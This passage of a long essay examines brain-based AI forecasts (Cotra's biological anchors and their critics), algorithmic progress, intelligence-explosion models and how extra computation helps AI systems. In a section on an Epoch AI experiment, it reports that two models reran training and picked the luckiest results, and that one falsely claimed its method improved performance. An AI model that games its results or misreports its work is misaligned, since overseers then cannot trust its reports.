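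Cotra began with Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and multiplied it by ten, because the designs of 2020 seemed less sophisticated than the brain's. The result was 10¹⁶ FLOP per "subjective second", the time a model takes to process as much data as a person does in one second. A model running at a tenth of human speed therefore needs the same FLOP per subjective second as one running at human speed. Cotra's framework doesn't depend on whether a slow thinker is less intelligent.

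The next step was to estimate how many parameters such a model would have. Neural networks typically perform 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter each time they process an input. Judging by how fast people speak, read and react, Cotra thought that 0.1 to 10 such passes per second would be enough. Together these ranges imply 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ parameters, and she centred her estimate on 3 × 10¹⁴. Larger models need more training data, so the full formula is

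training FLOP = F × H × KP^α.

F is the FLOP per subjective second and P is the number of parameters. KP^α is the number of training examples a model of that size needs, with K and α estimated from experiments on existing networks. H is the "effective horizon", roughly how many subjective seconds of data it takes to tell whether a change has made the model better or worse. H might be a few minutes at most for a model that handles customer service calls, but it could be a billion seconds for one that has to learn skills whose benefits take years to appear. Cotra considered H her biggest uncertainty.

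She used three ranges for H and added three other ways of deriving a training requirement from biology. Epoch AI gives these medians and weights:

| Anchor | Median training compute (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime: what one brain does from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, horizon up to 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome: as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
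| Neural network, horizon of 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, horizon of 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution: everything nervous systems have done since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The last 10% was for the possibility that all of these estimates are much too low. Even the lifetime figure includes a large upward adjustment. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, a brain performs only about 10²⁴ FLOP in its first 32 years (about 10⁹ seconds). Cotra raised this figure partly because engineers' designs are usually less efficient than nature's, and partly because a low figure would have made it quite likely that existing systems were already transformative.

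Cotra turned a computing requirement into a date by forecasting when that much computing would become affordable. She assumed that better methods would halve the necessary computation every two to three years, and that the price of computing would halve every two and a half years. She also assumed that spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025, until it reached 1% of the largest country's GDP.

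Take the most heavily weighted anchor, 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP. A $10,000 V100 chip running at a third of its peak rate for three years performs about 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar. At that price the training run would have cost $10¹⁷ in 2020, more than a thousand times the world's yearly output. By 2050, with a halving every two and a half years, methods and prices would each have improved by 2¹², or 4,096-fold. The cost would then be

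$10¹⁷ ÷ (4,096 × 4,096) ≈ $6 billion,

which a large company could pay. Combining all the anchors gave Cotra about an 8% chance that transformative AI would be affordable before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. She chose 2050 as her median.

### FLOPs as a local unit

In a 2023 post on the blog Windows on Theory, the computer scientist Boaz Barak called FLOPs "the local unit of intelligence" for large language models, as dollars are a local unit of wealth. A dollar buys different amounts in different countries and centuries, but within one place and time, people with more dollars are generally richer. Likewise, among models that share a general design and follow the best current practice, those trained with more compute will generally be more intelligent. This claim doesn't depend on an estimate of the brain's computing power.

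Barak's unit measures a total amount of computation, not a speed. The claim is explicitly limited to one kind of model, so it gives no way to convert between a language model's computation and a brain's.

Barak's biological comparison is weaker. He suggested that neurons are the local unit of intelligence for animals, since bigger brains have roughly corresponded to greater intelligence within the genus *Homo*. A commenter replied that Neanderthals had brains about as large as ours and that Einstein's was smaller than average. Barak conceded that the argument about FLOPs was probably sounder.

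Even for language models, the unit has become harder to apply. In 2023 Barak said that more than 99.9% of training compute went into pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Small, well-tuned models could already compete in conversation with models that had used a hundred times as much compute, but Barak attributed this to their usefulness, not their intelligence. Developers have since found other productive uses for compute, including much heavier training by trial and error, so two models with the same total can now differ in how it was divided among these uses.

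### Searle on Deep Blue

The philosopher John Searle, whose Chinese Room appeared earlier, reviewed Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* for The New York Review of Books in 1999. He argued that even if computers did everything Kurzweil said they would, this would be irrelevant to whether they understood anything. He did not dispute the hardware forecasts.

His main example was Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions per second and scored each final position on thousands of factors. Kurzweil suggested that it was doing more thinking than Kasparov. Searle answered that it wasn't thinking about chess at all, because its symbols meant chess pieces only to its programmers. He adapted the Chinese Room to chess by imagining a person who wins games by following a rule book but doesn't understand the games.

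Searle distinguished two senses of "intelligent". In the first, he is more intelligent than his dog because his mental processes let him solve problems that the dog can't. In the second, a pocket calculator is more intelligent than its owner at arithmetic because it gets better results, though it has no mental life. He thought Kurzweil shifted from the second sense to the first. In his view, a simulated brain needn't be conscious, just as a simulated stomach doesn't digest pizza.

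If Searle is right, no amount of computing power creates understanding. But a forecaster who relies on hardware trends can accept this without changing any predicted dates, because the forecasts are about what machines will be able to do. Legg and Hutter also define intelligence by results. Searle's argument matters much more to someone planning to upload their mind to a computer than to someone wondering when a machine will be able to do their job.

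### Twenty watts

Yudkowsky objects to the dates themselves. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would conclude that human-level AI becomes possible when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because brains and computers use energy so differently. They also use computation very differently. Yudkowsky argues that comparing their computing power looks more reasonable only because we know less about how either turns computation into thought.

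He argues that the date depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power it takes to build one at a given level of that knowledge. Forecasters have good graphs only for the first. He compares them to someone who looks for lost keys under a streetlight because the light is better there.

The number of machine operations needed to match one brain operation might also depend on the task. A neuron can fire at most about 200 times a second, so a brain can do no more than about a hundred steps in sequence in half a second. It makes up for this by working in parallel. A fast processor can do parallel work one step at a time, but adding parallel units doesn't in general speed up work that has to be done in sequence. Some tasks may therefore take the brain vastly more operations than they would take a machine.

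Yudkowsky thinks that estimates based on biology will mostly be too high, because knowledge accumulates and people look for methods that need less computation. In his dialogue, an anonymous person in about 2006 estimates that AI will take around 10⁴³ operations, the amount needed to repeat evolution. Cotra's central figures are many powers of ten lower, largely because researchers had meanwhile learned to train large networks by making many small corrections, which takes much less computation than blind search. Yudkowsky sees no reason to expect this to be the last such discovery.

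He also quoted "Platt's law", a half-serious rule that forecasters always put human-level AI thirty years away. Cotra's 2020 report gave a median of 2050, which fits the rule.

Holden Karnofsky, then one of Open Philanthropy's leaders, defended the report. In Cold Takes' *Forecasting Transformative AI the Biological Anchors Method in a Nutshell*, he called its method the best available for making a best guess. He also argued that it was better at setting bounds than at picking a year. If training one giant model would work, then by the time somebody can afford to do it, somebody will probably have built transformative AI that way or more cheaply. The median date is then a rough upper limit, and discovering a better method would not refute it.

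This reply answers much of the criticism, as long as the compute-heavy method would work at all. Yudkowsky doubted that it would, and suspected that GPT-type models would stop improving at about the level of a future GPT-4. Models have since gone far beyond GPT-4, but they have also gained new kinds of training and the ability to reason at length before answering, so it is hard to say how far the design he had in mind would have got on its own.

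### Algorithmic progress

If researchers find ways to reach the same result with less computation, the amount of computation a machine needs to match a brain falls. Measurements of algorithmic progress show how fast it falls but not how large it was to begin with, because they compare new AI systems with older ones and not with brains.

Cotra relied mainly on a study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They retrained successful image-recognition models from 2012 to 2019 until each matched AlexNet, the breakthrough model of 2012. The best model of 2019 needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months. Cotra assumed a slower halving time of two to three years, because she thought progress would be harder to achieve on a broad task than on a single well-defined test. She wrote that she had "done very little research into algorithmic progress trends".

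Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) examined the consequences of Cotra's assumption about training efficiency, which amounts to gains of about 30% a year. The research group Epoch AI used data from 2020 to 2025 to estimate gains of 200% a year, a threefold annual improvement. After six years, training would be about five times more efficient at the first rate and 729 times more efficient at the second.

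Cotra expected hardware prices to fall sixteenfold by 2030. If they do, the training run of 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP would still cost about $390 trillion at her rate of algorithmic progress. If algorithmic efficiency instead tripled every year, the run would cost about $106 billion, which is within the range of spending that Cotra thought possible.

Alexander reports a similar result from a full model. In 2023, Tom Davidson extended Cotra's model to include AI's help with AI research and got a median date of 2043. When John Crox put Epoch's figures into Davidson's version, the date moved to 2030. Cotra and Davidson were fairly accurate about spending and hardware prices, but they expected "effective compute", the product of computing power and efficiency, to grow 3.6-fold a year, and it grew 10.7-fold.

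Alexander suggests that the study of image recognition was misleading because AlexNet's performance had become easy to match. Researchers had already found most of the simple ways to save computation on that task, while much more room for improvement remained at the frontier.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) dispute what the threefold figure measures. Earlier research had implied that language-model training became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, or 2.5-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues tested the main improvements one by one on small models and could account for less than a tenfold gain. Adding other published improvements brought the total to less than a hundredfold. They traced most of the rest to the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer, the basis of current language models. The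 transformer's advantage grows with the amount of computation.

Suppose a new method is twice as efficient as an old one at 10¹⁸ FLOP, and its advantage doubles with every tenfold increase in computation. At 10²⁴ FLOP it is 128 times as efficient. Someone who measured efficiency at the frontier every year would record steady progress, even though researchers had made only one discovery and the rest of the gain came from using bigger computers.

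This helps both sides. Hardware forecasters can say that cheap computing both leads people to better methods and makes those methods more valuable. Yudkowsky can say that a single yearly rate was always the wrong way to describe new ideas. Cotra's rate seemed to imply that methods from before the transformer could have matched GPT-2, a language model from 2019, with about twice the computation, and he had asked whether anyone could have done that. If the advantage depends on scale, probably no one could have, and the shortfall would be worse for larger models.

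### When machines passed the brain figures

The fastest supercomputers have passed most of the well-known estimates of the brain's computing power. The table gives the year the top machine's LINPACK score first exceeded each one.

| Brain figure (operations per second) | Machine and year | AI at about that time |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ (Moravec, 1988) | Earth Simulator, 2002 | The first Roomba vacuum cleaners went on sale |
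| 10¹⁴ (Moravec, 1999) | BlueGene/L, 2005 | A driverless car finished a 132-mile desert course |
| 10¹⁵ (Carlsmith) | Roadrunner, 2008 | The best film recommenders combined about a hundred models |
| 10¹⁶ (Kurzweil) | K computer, 2011 | IBM's Watson won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* |
| 10¹⁷ (top of Carlsmith's main range) | Summit, 2018 | AlphaZero mastered chess, shogi and Go by playing itself |
| 10¹⁸ (Sandberg and Bostrom, spiking neurons) | Frontier, 2022 | OpenAI released ChatGPT |

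No machine has come close to Dettmers's 10²¹ on this test.

Nobody had human-level AI in 2002 or 2011, so matching a brain's estimated speed is clearly not enough to produce it. The table is a less fair test of the claim that AI methods follow once computing is cheap. *How Powerful Would a Genuinely Thinking Computer Have to Be?* (2022) notes that supercomputers were so expensive that AI researchers rarely got to use them. The machines mostly ran other work, such as climate simulations.

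Kurzweil forecast the speed of a $1,000 computer, and hardware at that price improved more slowly than he expected. Even the H100, a 2022 chip that cost tens of thousands of dollars, peaks at about a twentieth of the speed he expected $1,000 to buy in 2023. Millions of people were still using chatbots by 2023, before the cheap hardware that was supposed to make them possible had arrived, because companies were willing to pay for very large clusters.

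Moravec said that his assumption would fail if robots still lacked human or animal skills once their computers matched a brain. A single V100 chip reached 10¹⁴ FLOP/s in 2017, and robots with access to such chips could not tidy an unfamiliar kitchen. He could reply that 10¹⁴ was too low an estimate for the brain, but if a forecaster can raise the estimate whenever machines reach it without the expected abilities, no result could disprove the assumption.

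Cotra's anchors can also be roughly checked against recent training runs. Training GPT-3 took about 10²³ FLOP in 2020. If effective compute has grown 10.7-fold a year since then, the largest training runs of 2026 are equivalent to about 10²⁹ FLOP with 2020 methods. That is past the lifetime anchor but well short of the others. AI in 2026 is highly capable in some fields but has not yet changed the economy as the Industrial Revolution did, so the lifetime anchor was probably too low, as Cotra suspected.

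### Scoring the forecasts

As of late 2026, forecasters' most common error has been to underestimate AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts covering the previous 18 months. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress most, along with the general public. AI researchers did better but still expected slower progress than occurred, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

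FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems with known answers. In August 2025 Todd forecast that AI would solve 32% of them by the end of 2026, which was more than most people expected. AI had solved 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI system's computer-checked solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

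Cotra has also come to doubt her more recent forecasts. In January 2026 she forecast that year's progress in software engineering, and only a month later she wrote in Planned Obsolescence (2026) that her forecasts already felt "much too conservative".

Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effects on GDP or employment by now. Todd's scores cover many forecasting methods, not just extrapolation from hardware. They are evidence against the view that AI forecasts are mostly hype, but they don't show that comparing machines with brains is the right way to forecast AI.

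### What a correct date would show

If transformative AI arrives in 2030, as the corrected version of Davidson's model predicts, that would be good evidence that progress depends on effective compute in a fairly regular way. Alexander thinks the record already supports Cotra on this point, since no new approach had overturned the trend by early 2026.

An accurate forecast would be poor evidence for the estimate of the brain's computing power it relied on. When effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year, a tenfold error in the requirement moves the forecast date by only about a year. A thousandfold error would move it by about three years, and the whole of Carlsmith's main range for the brain, 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, by about four.

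The growth rate matters much more. Alexander estimated that GPT-3 was about twelve orders of magnitude short of the target. Closing that gap would take about 22 years if computing power grew 3.6-fold a year, and 12 years if it grew 10.7-fold. Cotra's date was late mainly because of the growth rate she assumed, which had nothing to do with biology.

Errors in a forecast can also cancel out. Scott Alexander wrote on Astral Codex Ten that Cotra's highest and lowest anchors roughly offset each other, so keeping only the most plausible anchor would barely change the result. He could not tell whether this was the method working as intended or just good luck.

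With enough forecasts, some will be right by chance. Chalmers lists dates of 2000 from the statistician I. J. Good, 2005 to 2030 from Vinge, 2021 from the young Yudkowsky and 2030 from Kurzweil. Yudkowsky later disowned his date and has given few others, though Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* mentions that he once, not entirely seriously, gave even odds on 2030. A correct date would be more convincing if the steps leading to it had also turned out right.

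In 2010, Chalmers thought that the biggest obstacle to human-level AI was software and that hardware trends were therefore a poor guide. He said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within thirty years. Software has since advanced much faster than he expected, largely through methods that use enormous amounts of computation, as the hardware forecasters had hoped.

### Explosions of speed, efficiency and intelligence

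Many forecasts also assume that AI will accelerate its own development. At a talk Kurzweil gave in about 2004, Yudkowsky asked him why hardware should keep improving at its old pace once machines could think thousands of times faster than its human designers. Kurzweil replied that the trend would continue because of the faster research.

Chalmers describes two kinds of runaway progress. In a speed explosion, machines design faster machines. If a doubling of speed takes two years of the designers' own time, the first takes two calendar years, the second one year, the third six months and so on. The total is

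2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years,

by which time the speed would be infinite if physics allowed it. In an intelligence explosion, which Good described in 1965, machines design more intelligent machines, and these are better at design in turn.

Growth in speed and growth in intelligence are logically independent. Each machine in a series could think twice as fast as the last without ever having an idea that the first would not eventually have had, and machines could also become more intelligent while running at the same speed. Chalmers assumes, as in the slow-thinker argument, that making a machine faster does not in itself make it more intelligent. But greater speed would help intelligence grow, because faster designers would produce each more intelligent machine sooner.

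Recent mathematical models often describe something different from both. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, discusses models in which AI systems already do research as well as people do. The usual equation is

rate of improvement = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β),

where A is the AI's computational efficiency, L is the amount of research labour and δ is how productive each researcher is. The exponent λ is at most 1, because researchers duplicate one another's work, and β is positive when good ideas get harder to find. If the researchers are all AIs, then L = C × A, where C is the available computing power. Substituting this gives

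rate of improvement = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β).

If λ is greater than β, each gain in efficiency provides more than the next one requires, and A would become infinite in a finite time.

Yet no individual AI in the equation becomes more intelligent. Suppose a company has enough chips to run a million AI researchers. If their efficiency doubles, the same chips can run two million, each as able as before. Ord therefore calls this an "efficiency explosion", or more precisely a labour explosion. It greatly increases throughput, but whether it makes the researchers collectively more intelligent is the same question Hutter left open about societies.

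Ord also argues that such models leave out the time needed to produce each new generation of AI. If training a successor always takes at least three months, there can be at most four generations a year, however fast the researchers think. Progress could still be extremely rapid, but it could not become infinite in a finite time unless the gap between generations shrank towards zero.

Ord thinks the models may understate what could happen, because AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent. Calculating how much this would add would require a measure of intelligence to replace efficiency in the equation. The modellers chose efficiency partly because they didn't have such a measure.

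## Whether more computation makes the same system more capable

Doubling the number of AI researchers in Ord's equation doesn't change how able each one is. But an AI system given more computing power sometimes solves a problem it failed to solve with less, even though the system itself is the same. If this happens routinely, a faster machine is in practice more capable, and it matters much less whether speed belongs in the definition of intelligence. If the gains soon level off, something other than speed must be limiting the system.

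A faster computer changes which problems a program solves before a deadline, but not which ones it would solve with unlimited time. Experiments can measure only what the program solves before a deadline.

### Answers that improve with waiting

Some methods give no answer until they are nearly finished. Someone who stops the LINPACK test's method halfway won't have the value of any unknown. The HPCG test's method keeps improving a guess, so stopping it early still gives a rough answer. That makes it an anytime algorithm, the kind of method that led Hutter to doubt that there is a clear boundary between speed and intelligence.

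The travelling-salesman problem has a simple anytime algorithm. The program starts with any route through all the cities, reverses a randomly chosen stretch of it, and keeps the new route if it is shorter. Extra time therefore never makes the route longer. The route shortens quickly at first, because a random route is full of obvious detours, and then more and more slowly. *Complexity no Bar to AI* mentions exact solutions for up to 85,900 cities, but by 2007 there was a route through 1,904,711 cities within 0.0474% of the shortest possible. Removing the last fraction of a percent can take an enormous amount of computation. The difference would hardly matter to a haulage company, though a small advantage may decide who wins between close rivals.

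An anytime algorithm also needs a way to tell which of two answers is better. To compare two routes, the program only has to add up the distances, but judging a chess move is harder.

### Rating points per doubling in chess

A chess program evaluates a move by scoring the positions it could lead to, assuming each side will play its best move. It searches one move ahead, then two, then three, and when time runs out it plays the best move found so far.

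*A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021) measured how much this extra looking ahead was worth to Stockfish 8, a chess program from 2016. The experimenter had it play a copy of itself that searched half as many positions, then had that copy play one that searched a quarter as many, and so on through twelve halvings. In steps of sixteenfold, the results were:

| Positions examined per move | Elo rating | Gain from 16 times the search |
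|---|---|---|
| 4,300 | 1903 | |
| 68,300 | 2802 | 899 |
| 1.1 million | 3205 | 403 |
| 17.5 million | 3302 | 97 |

The first doubling added 335 rating points, enough for the faster copy to take about 87% of the available points in games against the slower one. The last doubling added 14 rating points, enough to take about 52%.

Matches between versions of the same program tend to exaggerate rating differences, so the lowest ratings in the table are probably too low. But other tests also show the gains levelling off. *Useful data*, a collection of results from Stockfish's developers, implies that eight times the thinking time was worth about 390 points in very short games and 218 points in games six times as long. In the longer games, the side with extra time lost only 5 of 1,000 but drew 434. A player who is good enough can often hold a draw against a better one, and nobody can improve on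 perfect play, so the levelling off may have as much to do with chess as with search.

The developers also tried running eight searches in parallel instead of allowing eight times as much time. In the longer games, the parallel searches gained 179 points, compared with 218 for the extra time. Higher throughput therefore gave most of the benefit of a longer search without increasing the time per move.

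### New programs on old computers

Deep Blue examined 200 million positions per second, so it could examine 36 billion in three minutes, the time allowed for each move. Stockfish 8 needs roughly 100,000 positions per move to play at about Garry Kasparov's level, some 360,000 times fewer. This comparison is rough because the two programs did different amounts of work on each position. *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020) estimated that Stockfish 8 could have played at Kasparov's level on a home computer from 1994, and the 2021 study, by the same experimenter, revised the date to 1997. IBM used 30 processors and 480 special chess chips to beat Kasparov in 1997, but an ordinary home computer from that year would have been about enough if it had run a program from 2016.

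A modern computer alone does not make an old chess program as strong as a new one. In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021), Rebel 6, a program that had once run on a 90-megahertz Pentium, played Stockfish on a modern machine and lost all 1,000 games. A second experiment compared two programs closer in strength, and Stockfish 3, from 2013, needed about 32 times as much computation as Stockfish 13, from 2021, to play equally well. Processors at a similar price had become only eight times faster over those years. Giving the old program eight times the computation closed 30% to 50% of the gap, depending on the rating list used, so better programming accounts for the rest.

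Silver (2014), in *Komodo 8*, found an even clearer mismatch when a 2014 program on a smartphone won five points to one against a 2006 program on a desktop computer about 50 times faster. The match had only six games, however, and Silver measured the speed difference with the newer program. The older one may have used the desktop's processor less efficiently.

How much a better method helps also depends on how much computation it has. According to *Useful data*, Stockfish 14 needs about six times as much time to match Stockfish 17 in short games and sixteen times as much in longer ones. The transformer's advantage over older language-model designs similarly grows with computation.

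Another program, Lc0, relies more on what it learned in training than Stockfish does. In *Stockfish and Lc0, test at different number of nodes*, it played at a rating above 2200, well beyond most club players, without looking ahead at all. With 100 positions per move, it reached about 3000. But its neural network slows its search so much that 100 positions take roughly as long as 100,000 take Stockfish. Lc0 therefore compares much better with Stockfish when both search the same number of positions than when both search for the same amount of time.

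Chess programs' methods have improved partly because of faster computers, not only through insight. Stockfish's developers test their changes by having the program play thousands of fast games, which would have been impractical on the computers of 1997.

### How language models use extra computation

A language model does a roughly fixed amount of arithmetic for each token it writes, so the simplest way to give it more computation is to let it write more. Reasoning models do this by working through a problem in writing before they answer. For the 70-billion-parameter model described earlier, 10,000 tokens of reasoning take about 1.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP. At 24 tokens per second, the user waits about seven minutes, and extra chips don't shorten the wait much unless they speed up each token.

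Another way is to have the model attempt the same question many times in parallel and then choose an answer. This may be the most common answer, the one a second model scores highest, or one that passes a test. With enough chips, this takes little longer than one attempt. Teams of agents combine the two approaches. Each agent reasons at length, can use tools such as a programming environment, and messages the others about what it has found.

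OpenAI's o1 model made test-time compute prominent in September 2024. On the AIME, an American school mathematics competition, it solved 74% of the problems with one attempt each, 83% when it gave the most common of 64 answers, and 93% when a scoring program picked from 1,000 answers. In January 2025 DeepSeek reported a similar effect for R1-Zero, which scored 71.0% on the 2024 AIME with one attempt per problem and 86.7% with the most common of 64 answers. The 64 attempts used 64 times as much computation and removed a little over half of the errors.

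Longer reasoning also helped up to a point. In early 2025, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues trained a model called s1 and extended its reasoning by adding the word "Wait" whenever it was about to stop. Its score on the same competition rose from 50% to 57%. Further extensions brought no more improvement, and a model that is never allowed to stop may start repeating itself.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

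If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Here (1 − p)ⁿ is the chance that every attempt fails. If p is 1%, a hundred attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success, and 460 attempts give 99%. If p is one in a million, a hundred attempts give only a 0.01% chance. A system needs about 1/p attempts to have a good chance of success, so a very small p is little better than zero unless the system can make a very large number of attempts.

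A model's average success rate can be a misleading guide to how much repeated attempts will help. In 2024, Bradley Brown and colleagues tested a DeepSeek model on real software bugs. It fixed 15.9% of them with one attempt each, and 56% when it had 250 attempts at each bug and an automatic test identified the successes. If every bug had had the same 15.9% chance of being fixed, 250 attempts would have fixed practically all of them. The chances must have varied enormously between bugs, since the model fixed some within a few attempts and many not at all.

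The formula gives the chance that at least one answer is correct, but somebody still has to find it. Suppose that one answer in a thousand is right, and that a checker accepts every right answer and 1% of the wrong ones. Out of 100,000 answers, it will accept about 100 right ones and 999 wrong ones, so only about 9% of the accepted answers are right. Making more attempts produces more answers without improving that percentage.

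Taking a vote among many attempts can even make a model less accurate than a single attempt. If a model gives the right answer to a question 30% of the time and the same wrong answer 40% of the time, a vote among thousands of attempts will almost always be wrong.

More computation helps much more when answers can be checked reliably, especially if parts of a solution can be checked separately. Suppose that a proof needs 20 steps and that the model has an even chance of getting each one right. A complete attempt succeeds about once in a million tries (2²⁰). If the model can check each step and keep the correct ones, it needs about two tries per step, or 40 in all. Similarly, *Complexity no Bar to AI* points out that methods that use random choices and are occasionally wrong can be repeated until an error is less likely than a hardware fault caused by a cosmic ray.

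### Longer reasoning and worse answers

Longer reasoning can stop improving a model's answers, and it can also make them worse. In 2025, Aryo Gema and colleagues gave models easy questions with distracting details. In one, the models read about an apple and an orange, with a 61% probability that the apple was a Red Delicious, and had to count the fruits. The answer is two. Some models, including several of Anthropic's Claude models, became less accurate as they reasoned for longer because they tried to use the irrelevant probability.

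An anytime algorithm for routes avoids this problem because it never discards a shorter route for a longer one. A language model has no such safeguard, so it may reach the right answer early and then switch to a wrong one. The models in this study are old, and newer ones may be less affected by such distractions, but the study shows that more computation doesn't always improve a model's answer.

Practice is another way to use computation, but it helps only a system that can learn from it. Ou's *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* describes a test in which models play the same board game ten times. Google's Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Carbon, and Anthropic's Fable 5.2, were the first to improve substantially. Earlier models also used computation to play ten games, but they learned little from them.

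### An attempt to rediscover a training method

Research is a harder test, since nobody can tell the system which ideas are worth trying. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe an Epoch AI experiment in which two models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5, tried to invent an AI training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published. The human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, has a model teach itself from its own mistakes. Neither model had seen this method, and neither had internet access. Each was given thousands of dollars' worth of computing time for its experiments, in the form of 3,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one hour on one graphics chip).

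On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain. But it made training much slower, and the figure fell to 15% when Epoch AI compared the methods after similar amounts of time. Even that improvement seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Fable 5's method didn't improve performance, although the model claimed it had.

Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs and picked the luckiest results. If a useless method's scores vary at random, the best of ten runs will typically be about one and a half standard deviations above the average, and a careless reader will mistake that for progress. Both models recognised in their working that the repeats would inflate their scores, and Fable 5 described its reruns as an attempt "to fish for better checkpoints".

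A lack of ideas was only part of the problem. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, two newer models that seemed to have memorised the human paper, still couldn't match its result. Fable 5 couldn't match it either, even when the experimenters gave it the paper. If models fall short even when they know the answer, spending more computation on thinking up answers won't be enough.

The experiment had one target and one budget per model, so its results can't be extrapolated to larger budgets. Ten times the budget might have brought the models much closer to the target, or it might only have produced ten times as many lucky runs.

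### Ten thousand agents on one problem

A month earlier, far more computation had produced a far better result. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company's agents proved that the equations of fluid flow can lead to infinite speeds in a finite time, even if the fluid starts at rest and the force on it is smooth. The successful group had about 10,000 agents working at once. They found the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started, and by then they had exchanged 2.7 million messages and written about 130 billion tokens. A separate model then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

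Ten thousand agents working for 88 hours put in 880,000 agent-hours, which would have taken one agent about a century. A search that long would have been useless to OpenAI, so in this case higher throughput plainly had the same effect as greater capability.

It is less clear how much of the success was due to computation. OpenAI started the project because a new model had done unusually well on its tests, and it switched the agents to a version with further training during the run. It doesn't report what 1,000 agents would have achieved, or what 10,000 agents would have achieved with an older model. A better model and a bigger team also multiply each other's effect. If a new model raises the chance that one attempt succeeds from one in ten million to one in ten thousand, the chance of at least one success in 10,000 attempts rises from 0.1% to 63%. A single attempt would almost certainly fail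 with either model, so the improvement would be hard to notice.

OpenAI's staff also helped. They told some groups to prove that a fluid's flow always stays smooth and others to disprove it. After about 100 agents solved a related problem about frictionless fluids in 50 hours, the staff moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and showed them that solution. They also used a coding agent to collect the groups' most useful insights and pass them on. This made the search much more like the proof whose steps can be kept than like a million separate attempts.

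The agents also had a human idea to build on. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had found a way to combine an infinite series of well-behaved flows into one that reaches infinite speed, but the combined outside force was no longer smooth. They had concentrated on this force, although most experts left it out of the equations, according to Scientific American. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who were using AI to pursue the same approach, had already solved the frictionless problem with an outside force. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw that work before its release, but that it can't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models.

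The agents did more than complete the last step of a human plan, though. Their own solution to the frictionless problem used no outside force. A fair summary is that people had found a promising region to search, and the agents then searched it far faster than people could.

### Where computation can replace insight

The two results don't establish that computation can replace insight in mathematics but not in AI research. OpenAI's run used a much stronger model than those in Epoch AI's test. It also cost several million dollars, according to an employee's estimate reported by Quanta Magazine, while Epoch AI's test cost thousands of dollars for each model.

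*An apple picking model for AI R&D* also describes a success within AI research: TTT-Discover, a 2026 method that keeps training a model while it works on a problem. It rewrote a piece of code used in AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, and the new version beat the best human one by more than 15%. The experts who set the task thought its strategy was similar to the best humans' strategy, "but executed better". By contrast, the article credits people with Muon, a new training technique that cut the time of a standard training run by 21%.

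A program can measure the speed of a piece of code within moments, so it can try many versions and keep the fastest. Testing a new training method requires a training run. If each run takes 30 GPU-hours, 3,000 GPU-hours allow only a hundred runs, and chance can hide a small improvement or look like one. In mathematics, an agent can test an argument by reasoning through it, without waiting for an experiment, and a Lean proof leaves very little doubt about the result. How much extra computation helps probably depends more on how reliable each check is, and how much time and computation it takes, than on the field.

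Some research has no automatic check. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* argues that agents have made most of their measured progress on tasks where success is easy to verify, and it reports two case studies where it is not. In each, the agents had six days and thousands of dollars of computing to investigate the main question of an unpublished paper. They did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' original authors judged the results and rejected both. A longer run would have given the agents more results, but it would not have helped them tell which ones the authors would accept.

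Good checking isn't enough either if the system never produces anything worth checking. Vinge's fast dog could have a perfect proof checker for a thousand years and never submit a proof. Something, such as training, a human suggestion or its own earlier results, has to guide the system towards plausible ideas well enough to bring 1/p within the number of attempts it can make. A faster machine can then turn a likely failure into a likely success.

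## Whether AI systems already think faster than people

According to a popular argument, computers can think millions of times faster than people because their parts are millions of times faster. A graphics chip's clock ticks about a billion times a second, and a neuron rarely fires more than a hundred times a second, so the chip seems ten million times faster.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use a more cautious version in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They suppose that a machine needs 1,000 transistor operations to do the work of one spike. That still leaves it

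10⁹ ÷ (100 × 1,000) = 10,000

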